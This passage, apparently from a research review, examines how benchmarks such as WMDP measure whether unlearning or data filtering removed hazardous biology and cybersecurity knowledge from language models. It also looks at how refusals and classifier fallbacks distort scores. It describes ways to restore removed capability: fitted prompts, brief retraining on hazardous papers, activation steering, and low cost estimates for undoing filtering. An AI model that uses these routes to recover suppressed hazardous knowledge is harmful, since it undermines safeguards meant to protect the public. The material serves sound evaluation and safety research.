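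They also ran an experiment, which is better evidence. They trained a copy of a small Llama model on the WMDP biology questions until it had memorised them, fitted a prompt to that copy using seven questions, and gave the prompt to the original model, which had never undergone unlearning. Its score rose from 39.9 to 53.8 percent. They conclude that a prompt can inject knowledge, but the prompt may instead have only helped a small model answer by letter.

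The scoring rule makes these results even harder to interpret. For one unlearned model with one fitted prompt, Feng and colleagues measured 53.9 percent by letter scoring and 26.3 percent when they checked the model's written answers. A rise in the letter score therefore doesn't show that a user could get the information in words. The 26.3 percent also doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge, even though it is close to 25 percent. A model that writes its own answer isn't choosing among four options, so guessing wouldn't be expected to give it 25 percent.

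Settling these disputes requires a control, a model that never had the knowledge and goes through the same recovery test. TOFU has one because its facts are invented, so a developer can train a model without some of them. In *SHRED*, Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) trained this control and several unlearned models on the same 40 examples from the forget set. They then measured the average probability that each model assigned to the correct answers across the whole set. It rose by 0.05 in the control, 0.47 in the NPO model and 0.67 in the RMU model. If the examples taught all three models equally, new learning accounts for about a tenth of the NPO model's rise and a smaller share of the RMU model's, and the rest was recovery.

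That result concerns invented authors and may not carry over exactly to biology. WMDP has no reference model, although models whose developers filtered hazardous text out before training can serve as one. Recovery is still the much more likely explanation for the RMU model's rise to 62.4 percent. That model had five harmless examples to learn from, while Phi-1.5 had at least 100 questions of the same type as the test. The RMU model's score also stopped just short of its level before unlearning.

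### A fifth option

Reisizadeh and colleagues tested unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B, an open model, on WMDP's biology questions. The version unlearned with negative preference optimization (NPO) scored 26 percent with the usual four options. They then added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", and recorded how often each model chose it.

| Model | Chose one of the four answers | Chose "I don't know" |
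|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6% | 12.4% |
| After RMU | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| After NPO | 5.9% | 94.2% |

The four-option test made the NPO model choose among answers that it would otherwise almost never have chosen. Reisizadeh and colleagues call this over-forgetting, meaning that the method removed facts and also disrupted the model's ability to select an answer at all.

The researchers used answer-text scoring, and NPO's training had lowered the probability of text about hazardous biology. An apology contains no biology, so it would score highest whether or not the model could tell which of the other answers was right. Choosing it therefore doesn't show that the NPO model could recognize what it didn't know. A useful control would be a fifth option that is irrelevant but harmless, such as a remark about the weather. If the model also chose that option 94 percent of the time, the result would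 show only that it avoids text about hazardous biology.

Another of their experiments shows that the NPO model was not guessing at random, as the know-or-guess formula assumes. They drew up to 128 answers to each question and counted the question as leaked if any answer was correct. A respondent that picked a letter at random each time would be right at least once in eight draws on 90 percent of questions. The share of questions the NPO model leaked stayed at 26 percent however many answers they drew, so it must have been giving practically the same answer to a question every time. The RMU model's share rose with the number of draws, but this is poor evidence of knowledge because random guessing also produces a rise.

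Written replies are more informative. The researchers removed the options and had a second model grade what the unlearned models wrote. The RMU model revealed relevant information when they sampled its replies with high randomness, but almost none with low randomness. In one case it chose a wrong option and then wrote a reply containing some of the information that unlearning was supposed to remove. The NPO model revealed nothing, often because it wrote gibberish. When asked which country has the most peanuts contaminated with a certain fungus, it produced strings of placeholder symbols and an instruction to write a product description for a new kitchen appliance.

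A model that never learned a fact can behave differently from one that has unlearned it. Hu and colleagues asked several models for the birth date of one of TOFU's invented authors, which is June 9, 1951. The reference model, which had never seen the date, replied in a normal sentence with a wrong one, August 12, 1971. An RMU model gave the correct date. A model unlearned by gradient difference repeated a fragment of Cyrillic about 60 times, and another model declined to answer. On a four-option test, models that respond with a wrong date, repeated Cyrillic or a refusal could all score near 25 percent, but only the wrong date is the response one would expect from ignorance.

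### Separating targeted removal from general collapse

In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) look inside the model to find out how far the damage extends. They use three bodies of text: the material to remove, harmless material from the same field (such as general biology), and unrelated text from Wikipedia.

1. For each weight in the main parts of the network, measure how strongly a small change in it would affect the model's predictions on a body of text. In practice this is the average of the squared gradient. The values for all the weights together form a sensitivity profile.
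2. Compute the profile before and after unlearning, and express the size of the difference as a percentage of the original profile. This gives one number for each body of text.
3. If all three numbers are below 1.5 percent, class the change as a no-op, meaning that unlearning did almost nothing.
4. Otherwise, divide the number for Wikipedia by the larger of the other two. If the result is at least 0.75, and the Wikipedia number is above 1 percent, class the change as globally destructive.
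5. If neither applies, compare the target material with its harmless neighbours. The change is partially localised if the target's number is larger, and collateral dominant if it is not.

Researchers applied twelve unlearning methods to Llama-3.1-8B, then briefly retrained eleven of the resulting models on part of the removed material to see what knowledge returned. The table shows six of these retrained models. The general score covers all MMLU subjects except those in the fields closest to WMDP's.

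| Method | Class | Biology score after unlearning | General score after unlearning | Biology score after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | | 69.8% | 65.7% | |
| ATU | No-op | 69.8% | 65.7% | 70.5% |
| RMU | Partially localised | 32.9% | 64.7% | 69.4% |
| Adaptive-RMU | Collateral dominant | 26.9% | 61.4% | 68.7% |
| NPO | Collateral dominant | 52.9% | 62.9% | 69.4% |
| Gradient ascent | Globally destructive | 24.7% | 26.8% | 24.7% |
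| Gradient difference | Globally destructive | 24.7% | 24.0% | 27.2% |

Adaptive-RMU, a variant of RMU, and gradient ascent both brought the biology score within two or three points of chance. The Adaptive-RMU model could still answer most general questions, and retraining restored nearly everything it had lost, while the gradient ascent model was at chance on every subject and regained nothing. Ataee and Triantafillou attribute the apparent resistance of destructive methods such as gradient ascent to collapse, since a broken model cannot show knowledge even if it still has it.

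Averaged over biology and cybersecurity, the RMU model regained 27.4 percentage points, the Adaptive-RMU model 30.2 and the NPO model 15.9. NPO regained less because it had removed less, so its lower figure does not show that its unlearning was more durable. In biology, retraining restored at least 97 percent of the lost score for all five methods that had changed the model without wrecking it. Because the retraining used the removed material itself, it could have taught some answers as well as recovering them, and the study had no control model that worked normally but lacked the knowledge. Recovery is still the easier explanation for scores returning almost exactly to their old level across five different methods.

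All three collapsed models probably gave the same letter to almost every question. The models produced by gradient ascent, gradient difference and a third destructive method, SPUL, got 314, 314 and 313 of the 1,273 biology questions right, and 528, 528 and 529 of the 1,987 cybersecurity questions. With independent guessing, such counts would typically vary by about 15 questions in biology and 19 in cybersecurity.

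The classes predict recovery less well on other models. On Zephyr-7B, gradient ascent and gradient difference were both classed as globally destructive. Both left scores of 24.7 percent in biology and 24.3 percent in cybersecurity, and their general scores were 26.3 and 25.6 percent. After the same retraining, the gradient-difference model regained 0.3 points on average, while the gradient-ascent model regained 16.5, more than half of what it had lost. So a model can score near chance on both hazardous and general questions, look badly damaged internally, and still hold a good deal of hazardous knowledge that brief retraining can restore.

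The finer distinctions also need caution. RMU counts as partially localised on Llama-3.1-8B because its profile changed by 7.05 percent on the target material and 6.04 percent on the neighbouring material, a gap smaller than the uncertainty in the second number. The same method was collateral dominant on Zephyr-7B and had no measurable effect on the larger Qwen3-32B. Ataee and Triantafillou treat a class as describing one run on one model, and they caution that a changed profile may reflect suppression or rerouting of knowledge as well as removal. NPO's results also vary. Their NPO version of Zephyr-7B scored 45.7 percent on biology, while the one Reisizadeh and colleagues tested scored 26 percent. The name of an unlearning method is therefore weak evidence of what it did to a particular model.

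An evaluator who only wants to detect collapse can skip the internal measurements and give the model harmless questions in the same format. Questions from neighbouring subjects are the most useful. The Adaptive-RMU version of Llama got 71 percent on college biology, close to the nearly unchanged ATU model's 77 percent. But it got 31 percent on MMLU's virology questions, where the ATU model got 53, and 32 percent on computer security, where the ATU model got 82. It had lost almost everything it knew about these two legitimate subjects, yet its overall general score was still 61.4 percent.

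### Why 25 percent may be the wrong target

The usual standard of success assumes that a model without the removed material would score 25 percent. Hu and colleagues doubted this for cybersecurity and compared WMDP's questions with the documents that researchers use for removal. For each question, they checked whether any of the longer words in the correct answer appeared in the documents. They found at least one such word for 92.9 percent of the biology questions but only 46.1 percent of the cybersecurity questions.

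Many of the cybersecurity matches were accidental. The researchers read five and found that only one document contained anything relevant to its question (the form of a command). One of the other four questions asks about the rules by which Windows stores passwords, and its answer contains the word "special", while the matching document is about graphics memory on phones and contains "specially". Another question asks for the output of a short program, which a model has to work out and could not have memorised from any document.

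From this, Hu and colleagues estimate that the removal documents contain the information needed to answer about 10 to 15 percent of the cybersecurity questions. If that is right, removing only what the documents contain could not bring a typical model to chance. Zephyr-7B scores 44.6 percent on the cybersecurity questions before unlearning. Even if it had answered all the questions covered by the documents correctly, and had learned those answers nowhere else, reducing it to guessing on them would lower its score by 8 to 11 points, to between 33 and 37 percent. If it had answered them correctly no more often than the rest, its score would fall by only 2 or 3 points.

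This estimate is very rough. One relevant match in five is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1 percent to about 70 percent, so the documents could cover anywhere from almost none of the questions to a third of them. The researchers also had a reason to look for a mismatch, because their own unlearning method, SHRED, lowered the cybersecurity score by only 3 to 5 points. The most important finding, which doesn't depend on the exact share, is that more than half of the cybersecurity questions have no long answer word in common with the documents. A method that lowers the score all the way to 25 percent has therefore probably disrupted the model's ability to reason about computer security in general. Hu and colleagues make this point about RMU. The biology questions overlap with their documents far more, although nobody has checked how many of those matches are accidental.

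Some of the questions test knowledge that a safe model should keep. One that Hu and colleagues reproduce asks where to place a stack canary, a value that programs use to detect certain attacks, and the answer is at least as useful to a defender as to an attacker. A safe model should therefore score above 25 percent, even if the developer is using the documents only as a means to remove the whole hazardous capability and so might welcome a low score on questions whose answers the documents never taught. If one question in 15 is harmless in this way, a model that answers all of those correctly and guesses on the rest will score 30 percent, rising to 40 percent if one in five is harmless.

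The cybersecurity test has enough questions for an evaluator to easily distinguish a score of 25 percent from one of 30 percent. If a safe model should still score 30 percent, a model at 25 has lost harmless knowledge along with the hazardous kind, and a developer who keeps adjusting an unlearning method until the score reaches 25 is selecting for that damage. Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, say their method achieves "optimal forgetting" on the cybersecurity questions. They have more evidence than a single score, because they also found that the model had become much worse at predicting free-text answers in cybersecurity but had lost almost nothing in general computing. Even so, evaluators have to decide which questions a safe model should still get right before they can call any score optimal.

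A working model that knew no hazardous biology could still score well above 25 percent if it had learned to use surface clues, such as which option is longest. An unlearned model that scores exactly 25 percent either is not using such clues or can no longer choose between options.

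## Models trained without hazardous biology text

O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, one on ordinary text and the others on text from which they had removed hazardous biology, a practice called data filtering. The filtered models are about as close as anyone has come to models known never to have had the hazardous knowledge, a comparison that tests of unlearning on WMDP usually lack. Yet the most strictly filtered model scores 39.9 percent on WMDP's biology questions when it answers by letter.

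### How the filter works

Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were web text, and the last 50 billion included many more scientific papers and question-and-answer examples. The researchers stopped at a model size and training length at which the unfiltered model scored just above 50 percent on WMDP biology, so even that model has only modest knowledge.

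A larger language model extracted technical terms from about 15,000 papers on hazardous biology, and further checks reduced these to a blocklist of 6,178 terms. The strong filter discards every document that contains at least two of them. It removed 8.4 percent of the documents in the first stage of training and 9.4 percent in the second. The weak filter is identical in the first stage, but in the second it sends flagged documents to a small classifier and discards only those that the classifier also flags. This removed 5.0 percent of the second-stage documents.

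On a labelled sample that included web pages, the blocklist caught 98 percent of the hazardous documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. One discarded document was an encyclopedia article about a college basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19. Removing harmless documents did little damage to the model's general knowledge. The strongly filtered model scored 43.2 percent on MMLU, against 44.9 percent for the unfiltered one, so it can clearly answer multiple-choice questions by letter.

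The papers used to build the blocklist include some that were also used to write biology questions for WMDP. The filter therefore closely targets the test, and the model might know more about equally hazardous biology covered in other papers than its WMDP score suggests.

### Four scores for one model

The table compares the unfiltered and strongly filtered models. The last column shows how far the filtered model's score is from 25 percent, in standard errors of a score obtained by guessing.

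| Questions and scoring rule | Number | Unfiltered | Strongly filtered | Distance from chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions, by letter | 1,273 | 52.8% | 39.9% | +12.3 |
| Shortcut questions, by letter | 405 | 73.3% | 49.1% | +11.2 |
| Remaining questions, by letter | 868 | 43.2% | 34.7% | +6.6 |
| Suitable questions, by cloze scoring | 1,076 | 36.3% | 24.4% | −0.4 |

By the know-or-guess formula, the filtered model's known fraction is 20 percent on all questions and 13 percent on the questions without shortcuts. With cloze scoring, it is zero.

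The first three rows come from the paper's breakdown of WMDP by type of question. The cloze scores come from a separate comparison of filter combinations, where the filtered model scored 35.4 percent on the 868 questions instead of 34.7. The breakdown's percentages correspond to 199 correct answers on the shortcut questions and 301 on the other 868, a total of 500, but its score on all questions corresponds to 508. Even if all eight missing answers belong to the 868 questions, the score there rises only to 35.6 percent, so the conclusions below hold whichever figure is right.

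The pattern appeared in all four models that O'Brien and colleagues trained with different combinations of the strong and weak filters. When scored by letter, all four got between 34.0 and 36.8 percent on the 868 questions, at least six standard errors above chance. With cloze scoring, they got between 24.4 and 26.8 percent, and none differed significantly from chance.

### Shortcut questions

To find the shortcut questions, O'Brien and colleagues showed three larger models only the four answer options from WMDP questions. The models scored 54.7, 51.4 and 50.1 percent. The researchers classed the 405 questions that all three models answered correctly as shortcut questions and the other 868 as robust.

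A score of 50 percent without the questions shows that 1/k is the wrong estimate of an ignorant model's score on this test. A model that reads well may notice that one option is more detailed or more carefully qualified than the rest. Even always choosing the longest option scores 46 percent, six points more than the strongly filtered model. The filtered model's score is 12 standard errors above 1/k, so it isn't picking at random, but it could score that well without knowing any hazardous biology.

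More capable models probably also score higher on subjects they don't know, since they are better at using clues in the questions. A large modern model trained without any hazardous biology text might score 50 percent or more on the full test. An evaluator who expected such a model to score 25 percent would wrongly conclude that the data filter had failed.

However, a model that answers correctly without seeing the question may still be using knowledge of biology. One of the shortcut questions that O'Brien and colleagues reproduce is about what an enzyme does when influenza viruses replicate. The correct option, which is also the longest, is that it copies the virus's genetic material. A reader who knows some virology could recognise this as the only true statement on the list without seeing the question.

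Such cases appear to be common. Filtering lowered the score by 24 points on shortcut questions and by 8.5 points on the others. If the clues were only length and style, removing biology from the training text should have had little effect on the score on shortcut questions. Filtering roughly halved the known fraction on both sets, from 64 to 32 percent on the shortcut questions and from 24 to 13 percent on the rest. Discarding the shortcut questions therefore removes some evidence of real knowledge.

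The filtering also leaves some clues behind, because a question stays in the robust set if at least one of the three models missed it. In the published totals, the best of the three, Llama 3.3 70B, answered 696 of the 1,273 questions correctly from the options alone. Removing the 405 shortcut questions leaves it with 291 correct answers out of 868, or 33.5 percent. The same calculation gives 28.7 and 26.8 percent for the other two models. These figures understate the remaining clues, because the filtering removed every question that all three models answered correctly.

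The filtered model's 34.7 percent on the robust questions is only about a point higher than Llama's score when it saw only the answer options for the same questions. Llama is ten times larger and may be better at exploiting clues in the options, so this doesn't prove that the filtered model relied on them. Giving the filtered model only the options would test this directly, by showing how much of its score it keeps without the questions.

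WMDP's cybersecurity questions may have the same weakness. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, removed facts from a model and then tried to restore its score by training it on other facts from the same field. The correct answer was the longest option in 11 of the 21 questions on which accuracy rose (52 percent), compared with one of the other seven (14 percent). They suspect that some of the apparent recovery was better guessing, but with so few questions, the difference could easily be luck.

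### Which score describes the model's knowledge

Cloze scoring hides the options, which removes most of the clues that come from comparing them. The filtered model scored 24.4 percent, which is what a guesser would get, and the one-sided upper limit on the fraction of questions it knows is about 2 percent. It would comfortably pass the equivalence test described earlier with the margin set at 5 percent.

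This score could miss a little knowledge in a filtered model, because cloze scoring detects less knowledge than letter scoring in every model. On the full biology test, Google's Gemma-3 4B scores 61.0 percent by letter and the unfiltered model scores 52.8 percent, but both score about 36 percent by cloze. Gemma's known fraction is therefore 48 percent by letter scoring and 15 percent by cloze scoring. Shortcuts explain part of the difference, but Gemma's known fraction by letter is still 37 percent on the robust questions alone.

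Low sensitivity doesn't explain the whole result. On the robust questions, the filtered model kept about half of the unfiltered model's margin over chance (9.7 points out of 18.2). If it had kept half of the knowledge, and cloze scoring were only less efficient at detecting knowledge, it should also have kept about half of the unfiltered model's cloze margin and scored around 31 percent. It scored more than six points lower, a difference well outside sampling error. Whatever helps the filtered model on the multiple-choice version depends almost entirely on seeing the options.

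A model trained without this text could be getting some answers right by using clues in the wording, or general biology that rules out an implausible option. It could also be familiar enough with the right answer to recognise it but not to produce it. Sondej and Yang trained a model to make the text of hazardous answers improbable, and found that it became much less able to recall the answers but could still recognise them in a multiple-choice list. They consider recognition much less harmful than recall, which seems right for a user who wants information, since such a user doesn't already have a list of four answers that includes the correct one.

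The cloze score is therefore the best of these measures of what the model could tell someone unprompted, and it suggests the model could tell them almost nothing. The 34.7 percent score is better read as an upper bound on weaker forms of knowledge, since clues inflate it by an unknown amount. The 39.9 percent score is the most comparable with other published WMDP results, but it depends as much on how the questions were written as on the model.

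### Checks for real ignorance

A filtered model might also score low because it is unfamiliar with the test format, even if it knows the biology. This could happen if the blocklist removed many exam-style documents. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by further training two finished models, the unfiltered one and the weakly filtered one, on 98,764 multiple-choice documents on general subjects that they had screened with their blocklist. They did not run this test on the strongly filtered model in the table above.

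| Model | Robust questions before practice | After practice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.6% | 45.6% | +2.1 |
| Weakly filtered | 33.9% | 35.8% | +2.0 |

Practice with the multiple-choice format helped both models by the same small amount, leaving the gap between them at just under 10 points. If the filtered model had scored lower because the format was unfamiliar, practice should have helped it more than the other model. The result is unsurprising because both models had already been trained on 8.4 billion tokens of instruction data that included multiple-choice questions.

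Further training provides a stronger check, and its result is clearest when the training text is harmless. Training on encyclopedia articles unrelated to biology can't teach a model the answers to WMDP, so a rise in its score would mean that it already had them. The filtered models' scores didn't change. O'Brien and colleagues ran the same test on a model they had trained on unfiltered text and then treated with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that diverts a model's internal activity from its usual course when it processes hazardous text. The training quickly restored that model's hazardous knowledge.

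Before the extra training, the circuit-broken model scored closer to 25 percent on the robust questions than the filtered models did. Ranking the two safeguards by how close the letter score was to chance would therefore have favored circuit breaking, which hid knowledge the model still had, over filtering, which had kept the models from learning it. Cloze scoring reversed the order, with the filtered models scoring slightly lower.

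The researchers then trained the models on the hazardous papers for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Because the papers can teach the missing facts, the important measure is how fast the score rises. A model that already has this knowledge should improve almost at once. The filtered models' scores stayed low for more than ten times as long as those of models with safeguards added after training, as expected if the filtered models were learning the material for the first time.

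One attack raised the filtered models' letter scores surprisingly far. The researchers used 32 separate questions to find a fixed change to the model's internal activity that made it answer them correctly, then applied the same change to the rest of the test. The attack produced no similar rise in cloze scores. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice questions, which would fit the evidence on shortcuts. An evaluator who measured only the letter score could have mistaken the higher score for recovered knowledge.

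### When the prompt contains the answer

All these checks test what the model remembers. To find out how well it can use information it is given, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts of papers on hazardous biology. They told it to write questions that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. They then tested each model with and without the abstract in the prompt.

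Like the unfiltered model, the filtered models did well when given the abstracts. They had never learned the facts, but they could still find the answer in a technical passage. This suggests that their low scores without the abstracts came from missing knowledge rather than an inability to handle biological text. A model with that inability, like the unlearned model in the previous section that wrote gibberish, would fail in both conditions.

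A near-chance score from a filtered model is therefore weak evidence of how the same model would perform when connected to a search engine or a folder of papers. How much this matters depends on what the model adds to what the user could learn from the papers alone. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a user who can search for hazardous papers could read them without the model's help. That is reassuring if the user needs a single fact that one paper states plainly, but less so if the user can't understand the papers or needs to combine many of them. Their questions tested only the single-fact case.

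Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it fail even when the prompt contained the answer, so the two methods address different weaknesses. No model withstood being both trained further on the hazardous papers and given an abstract in the prompt.

### Later tests of data filtering

The best independent support comes from *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), which used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Rathi and Radford trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, some on text without medical documents and others on text with only the medical words and phrases removed. The largest filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions and lost little or nothing on other subjects. Cloze scoring gave similar results.

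These models also answered ordinary health questions, and another model graded their written replies. The model trained without medical words and phrases answered correctly about a tenth as often as the unfiltered one. Some of its replies were fluent but false, such as one that called dry lips a possible symptom of cancer or heart disease, and others just repeated one word. Removing whole documents from the training data damaged the replies less, although the resulting model had also scored near chance on the exams. Two models with near-chance scores can therefore differ noticeably in how much useful information their written replies contain.

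Evidence on how long filtering lasts is more mixed. Rathi and Radford measured how much medical text a filtered model must be trained on before it predicts such text as well as an unfiltered model does. Models filtered by removing words and phrases needed 13 times as much text as models treated with RMU, the unlearning method described in the previous section. Models filtered by removing whole documents, the method O'Brien and colleagues used, needed only 1.5 times as much as the RMU models. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used a similar measure on a model with 1 billion parameters and found that about 100,000 tokens of medical papers offset document filtering. That is roughly the length of a novel, or about a three-thousandth of the text used in the longest attack on the 6.9-billion-parameter models.

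These results contradict the earlier ones less sharply than they appear to. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, and 100,000 tokens are too few to cover a medical education, so a model that predicts the text as well as an unfiltered one may still not know the facts. Measuring text prediction is useful for small models, though, because their accuracy can stay near chance while their knowledge changes. Glarou and Jaggi therefore tested medical knowledge by the probability each model gave to the text of the correct answer. By that measure, filtering alone had clearly made their models worse at medicine, and suppressing medical text during training made them worse still, although all of them might have scored near 25 percent on accuracy.

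In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) question how much protection filtering gives once anyone can download a model. They estimate that one of the long training runs by O'Brien and colleagues would cost about $50 in computing time if the attacker already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues had argued that obtaining the text would be the harder part, given how much WMDP had cost to make.

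That obstacle is much smaller for the models that Maiwald and colleagues studied, which learn from protein sequences instead of prose. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins statistically equivalent to that of unfiltered models. But most of the missing sequences are public, and training on them restored the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model. Training only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins also closed 63 percent of the largest filtered model's original gap in predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. Skills that models can also learn from permitted data are evidently harder to filter out than isolated facts.

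Good evaluations of biological models also look for knowledge that ordinary tests miss. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) examined Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers had excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from its training data. The study fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activity, using 37 examples, to predict how severe a disease different influenza viruses cause. On 332 further examples, this classifier did 77 percent better than the best one fitted in the same way to a general language model. The study concludes that Evo 2 probably acquired harmful knowledge despite the filtering. However, a language model is a poor baseline for a DNA model, and it would be fairer to compare Evo 2 with a version trained on unfiltered data.

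Each such pair of models requires two full training runs. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a way to approximate a pair with a single model, using less compute. The method steers what the model learns about a subject such as virology into a separate module, which the developer can switch off. The remaining model behaves roughly like one trained on data with that subject filtered out. An evaluator could run a hazardous-knowledge test with the module on and again with it off. The score with the module off could then replace the 25 percent expected from random guessing as the estimate of what a model of the same general ability would score without the hazardous knowledge.

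## Refusals counted as wrong answers

A model that has learned hazardous biology can still score badly if it declines to answer or if a filter blocks the question. Independent testers ran into this problem in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which it called its most capable generally available model to date. Anthropic used classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or copying the model's abilities. In Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged requests. Most testers used the programming interface, where a flagged request was refused unless the tester had switched on the same fallback. Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers broad, so they caught most requests about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones.

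### How testers scored Claude Fable 5

Testers could count each blocked question as a failure, accept the answer from Opus 4.8, or report both results. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, accepted the fallback answers and published blended scores. Fallback occurred on about 8 percent of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests, mostly on science questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, fallback occurred on 9 percent of tasks, and the blended score was 53 percent, more than 7 points above the score of Opus 4.8 alone. Opus 4.8 answered the blocked 9 percent in both cases, so the lead must have come from the other 91 percent, where Fable 5's advantage was slightly larger than the published gap.

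Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, explains in *Claude Fable 5* (2026) that it used the fallback because the model refused a high share of biology and cybersecurity questions. The company also published a second set of scores that counted every refusal as a failure. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, compares the two sets. The overall Vals Index fell only from 75.14 to 74.92 percent when refusals counted as failures. On GPQA Diamond, a four-option test of graduate-level science, the score fell from 93.18 to 55.56 percent, which moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th.

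If both GPQA scores come from the same run, they also show roughly how many questions the filters blocked. The difference of 37.6 points is the share of questions that Opus 4.8 got right after a block, so the filters blocked at least that many. They blocked at most 44.4 percent, because Fable 5 answered 55.56 percent correctly. Since at least 37.6 percent were blocked, Fable 5 answered at most 62.4 percent of the questions, and its accuracy on those was at least 89 percent.

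Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, reported that Fable 5 refused about 35 percent of them. On the tasks Fable 5 completed without help, it passed 22.8 percent, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 23.8 percent and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8 percent. On the whole set, Fable 5 with its fallback passed 22.0 percent and GPT-5.5 passed 24.0 percent. GPT-5.5 did about equally well on both, which suggests that the tasks Fable 5 completed without help were about as hard as the rest.

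An evaluator who uses default settings may not notice refusals. Inspect is the UK AI Security Institute's software for running evaluations. According to its documentation page *Fallbacks*, a refusal typically scores zero, "which is indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task". Evaluators can set Inspect to report an error whenever a model refuses. If they use a fallback model, Inspect records which model wrote each answer.

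### What each scoring rule assumes

Let r be the share of questions that the model or its filter refuses, p the model's accuracy on the questions it answers, and k the number of options. The table shows the scores for a model that refuses 69 percent of the questions on a four-option test and answers 80 percent of the rest correctly. The last column applies the know-or-guess formula to each score.

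| Treatment of refusals | Formula | Score | Known fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as wrong | (1 − r)p | 24.8% | 0% |
| Credited as guesses | (1 − r)p + r/k | 42.1% | 23% |
| Dropped | p | 80.0% | 73% |

Crediting refusals as guesses assumes that the model would have scored at chance on the refused questions. Dropping them assumes that it would have been as accurate on those questions as on the ones it answered. Counting them as wrong scores the model lower on those questions than random guessing, which would get a quarter of them right. If a second model answers the refused questions with accuracy q, the blended score is (1 − r)p + rq, where r is the share of questions refused and p is the first model's accuracy on the rest. The launch version of Fable 5 refused nearly all biology questions, so on a test made up only of those, with Opus 4.8 answering the refused ones, the blended score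 would have measured almost entirely Opus 4.8's accuracy.

When refusals count as wrong, a model that refuses a fraction r of the questions and answers the rest with accuracy p scores at chance on a k-option test if r = 1 − 1/(kp). On a four-option test, a model that is right on half of the questions it answers scores 25 percent if it refuses half the questions, and a model that is right on every question it answers scores 25 percent if it refuses three-quarters. A model that refuses more than three-quarters must score below 25 percent, however much it knows. Refusals therefore produce near-chance scores mainly on mixed tests, where the model answers some questions and refuses many others. If the filter blocks nearly every question, the score is close to zero, which an evaluator is more likely to notice.

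An evaluator can't use any of these rules to determine how accurate the model would have been if it had answered every question. That accuracy must lie between (1 − r)p, if all its answers to the refused questions would have been wrong, and (1 − r)p + r, if all would have been right. For the model in the table, the bounds are 24.8 and 93.8 percent. If the model would do at least as well as a guesser on the refused questions, the lower bound rises to 42.1 percent.

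Fable 5's GPQA result gives a lower bound of 55.6 percent and an upper bound of at least 93.2 percent. TheZvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic's own testing put the score at 94 percent. The lower bound, which counts refusals as failures, therefore underestimated what the model knew by nearly 40 points. It may still fairly describe what a customer without the fallback would get. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* argues that a score taken without the filters would describe a model the public can't use. Both scores are worth reporting, because a filter can fail or change while the model's knowledge stays the same.

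The gap between the bounds is always r, however many questions the test has. Even a few refusals can therefore make an equivalence test inconclusive. Suppose a model guesses on every WMDP biology question it answers, and the evaluator sets the margin at a known fraction of 5 percent, as in the earlier example. That margin is 3.75 points above chance, and sampling error takes up about 2 of them. If the evaluator assumes the model would have answered every refused question correctly, the rest of the margin allows only about 29 refusals among the 1,273 questions.

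### When the refused questions are the hazardous ones

Dropping refusals avoids penalizing the model for declining or crediting it for answers it didn't provide, but it relies on refusals being unrelated to what the model knows and to what the test is meant to measure. That is unlikely on a test of hazardous knowledge, because filters and refusal training target the hazardous questions.

In an extreme invented case, the filter blocks the 300 most hazardous of 1,000 four-option questions. The model could answer all 300 correctly, but it guesses on the other 700. Its score is 25 percent if the evaluator drops the refusals or credits them as guesses, and 17.5 percent if they count as wrong. Without the filter, it would score 47.5 percent. Dropping refusals can also overstate a model's dangerous capability. A model that knows general biology well but has never learned the hazardous part could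 score 80 percent on the questions that the filter lets through.

LatchBio, a company that makes software for biologists, found that Fable 5.1, the version released in September 2026, refused tasks very selectively. The model almost always refused tasks about how pathogens evade immunity, resist drugs or adapt to new hosts, but never refused tasks about laboratory animals such as zebrafish and mice. On one test of therapeutics, it answered only 7 of 100 tasks. Even if all seven answers were right, its accuracy could have been anywhere from 7 to 100 percent had it answered every task. LatchBio concluded that a numerical comparison with Claude Opus 5 would be difficult because the tasks Fable 5.1 answered were few and differed in difficulty. It described examples of better reasoning instead.

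Results in Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) show how much scores can differ between the treatments. SRE Bench tests site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. A fallback model helped on 195 of its 262 tasks. The published score was 22.90 percent (60 tasks passed) with this help and 10.69 percent (28 tasks passed) with every assisted task counted as a failure. Fable 5.1 therefore passed 41.8 percent of the 67 tasks it did alone, while the pass rate on assisted tasks was 16.4 percent. The assisted tasks may have been harder, the fallback models may have been weaker, or both. If Fable 5.1 had done every task alone, its score could have been anywhere from 10.7 to 85.1 percent.

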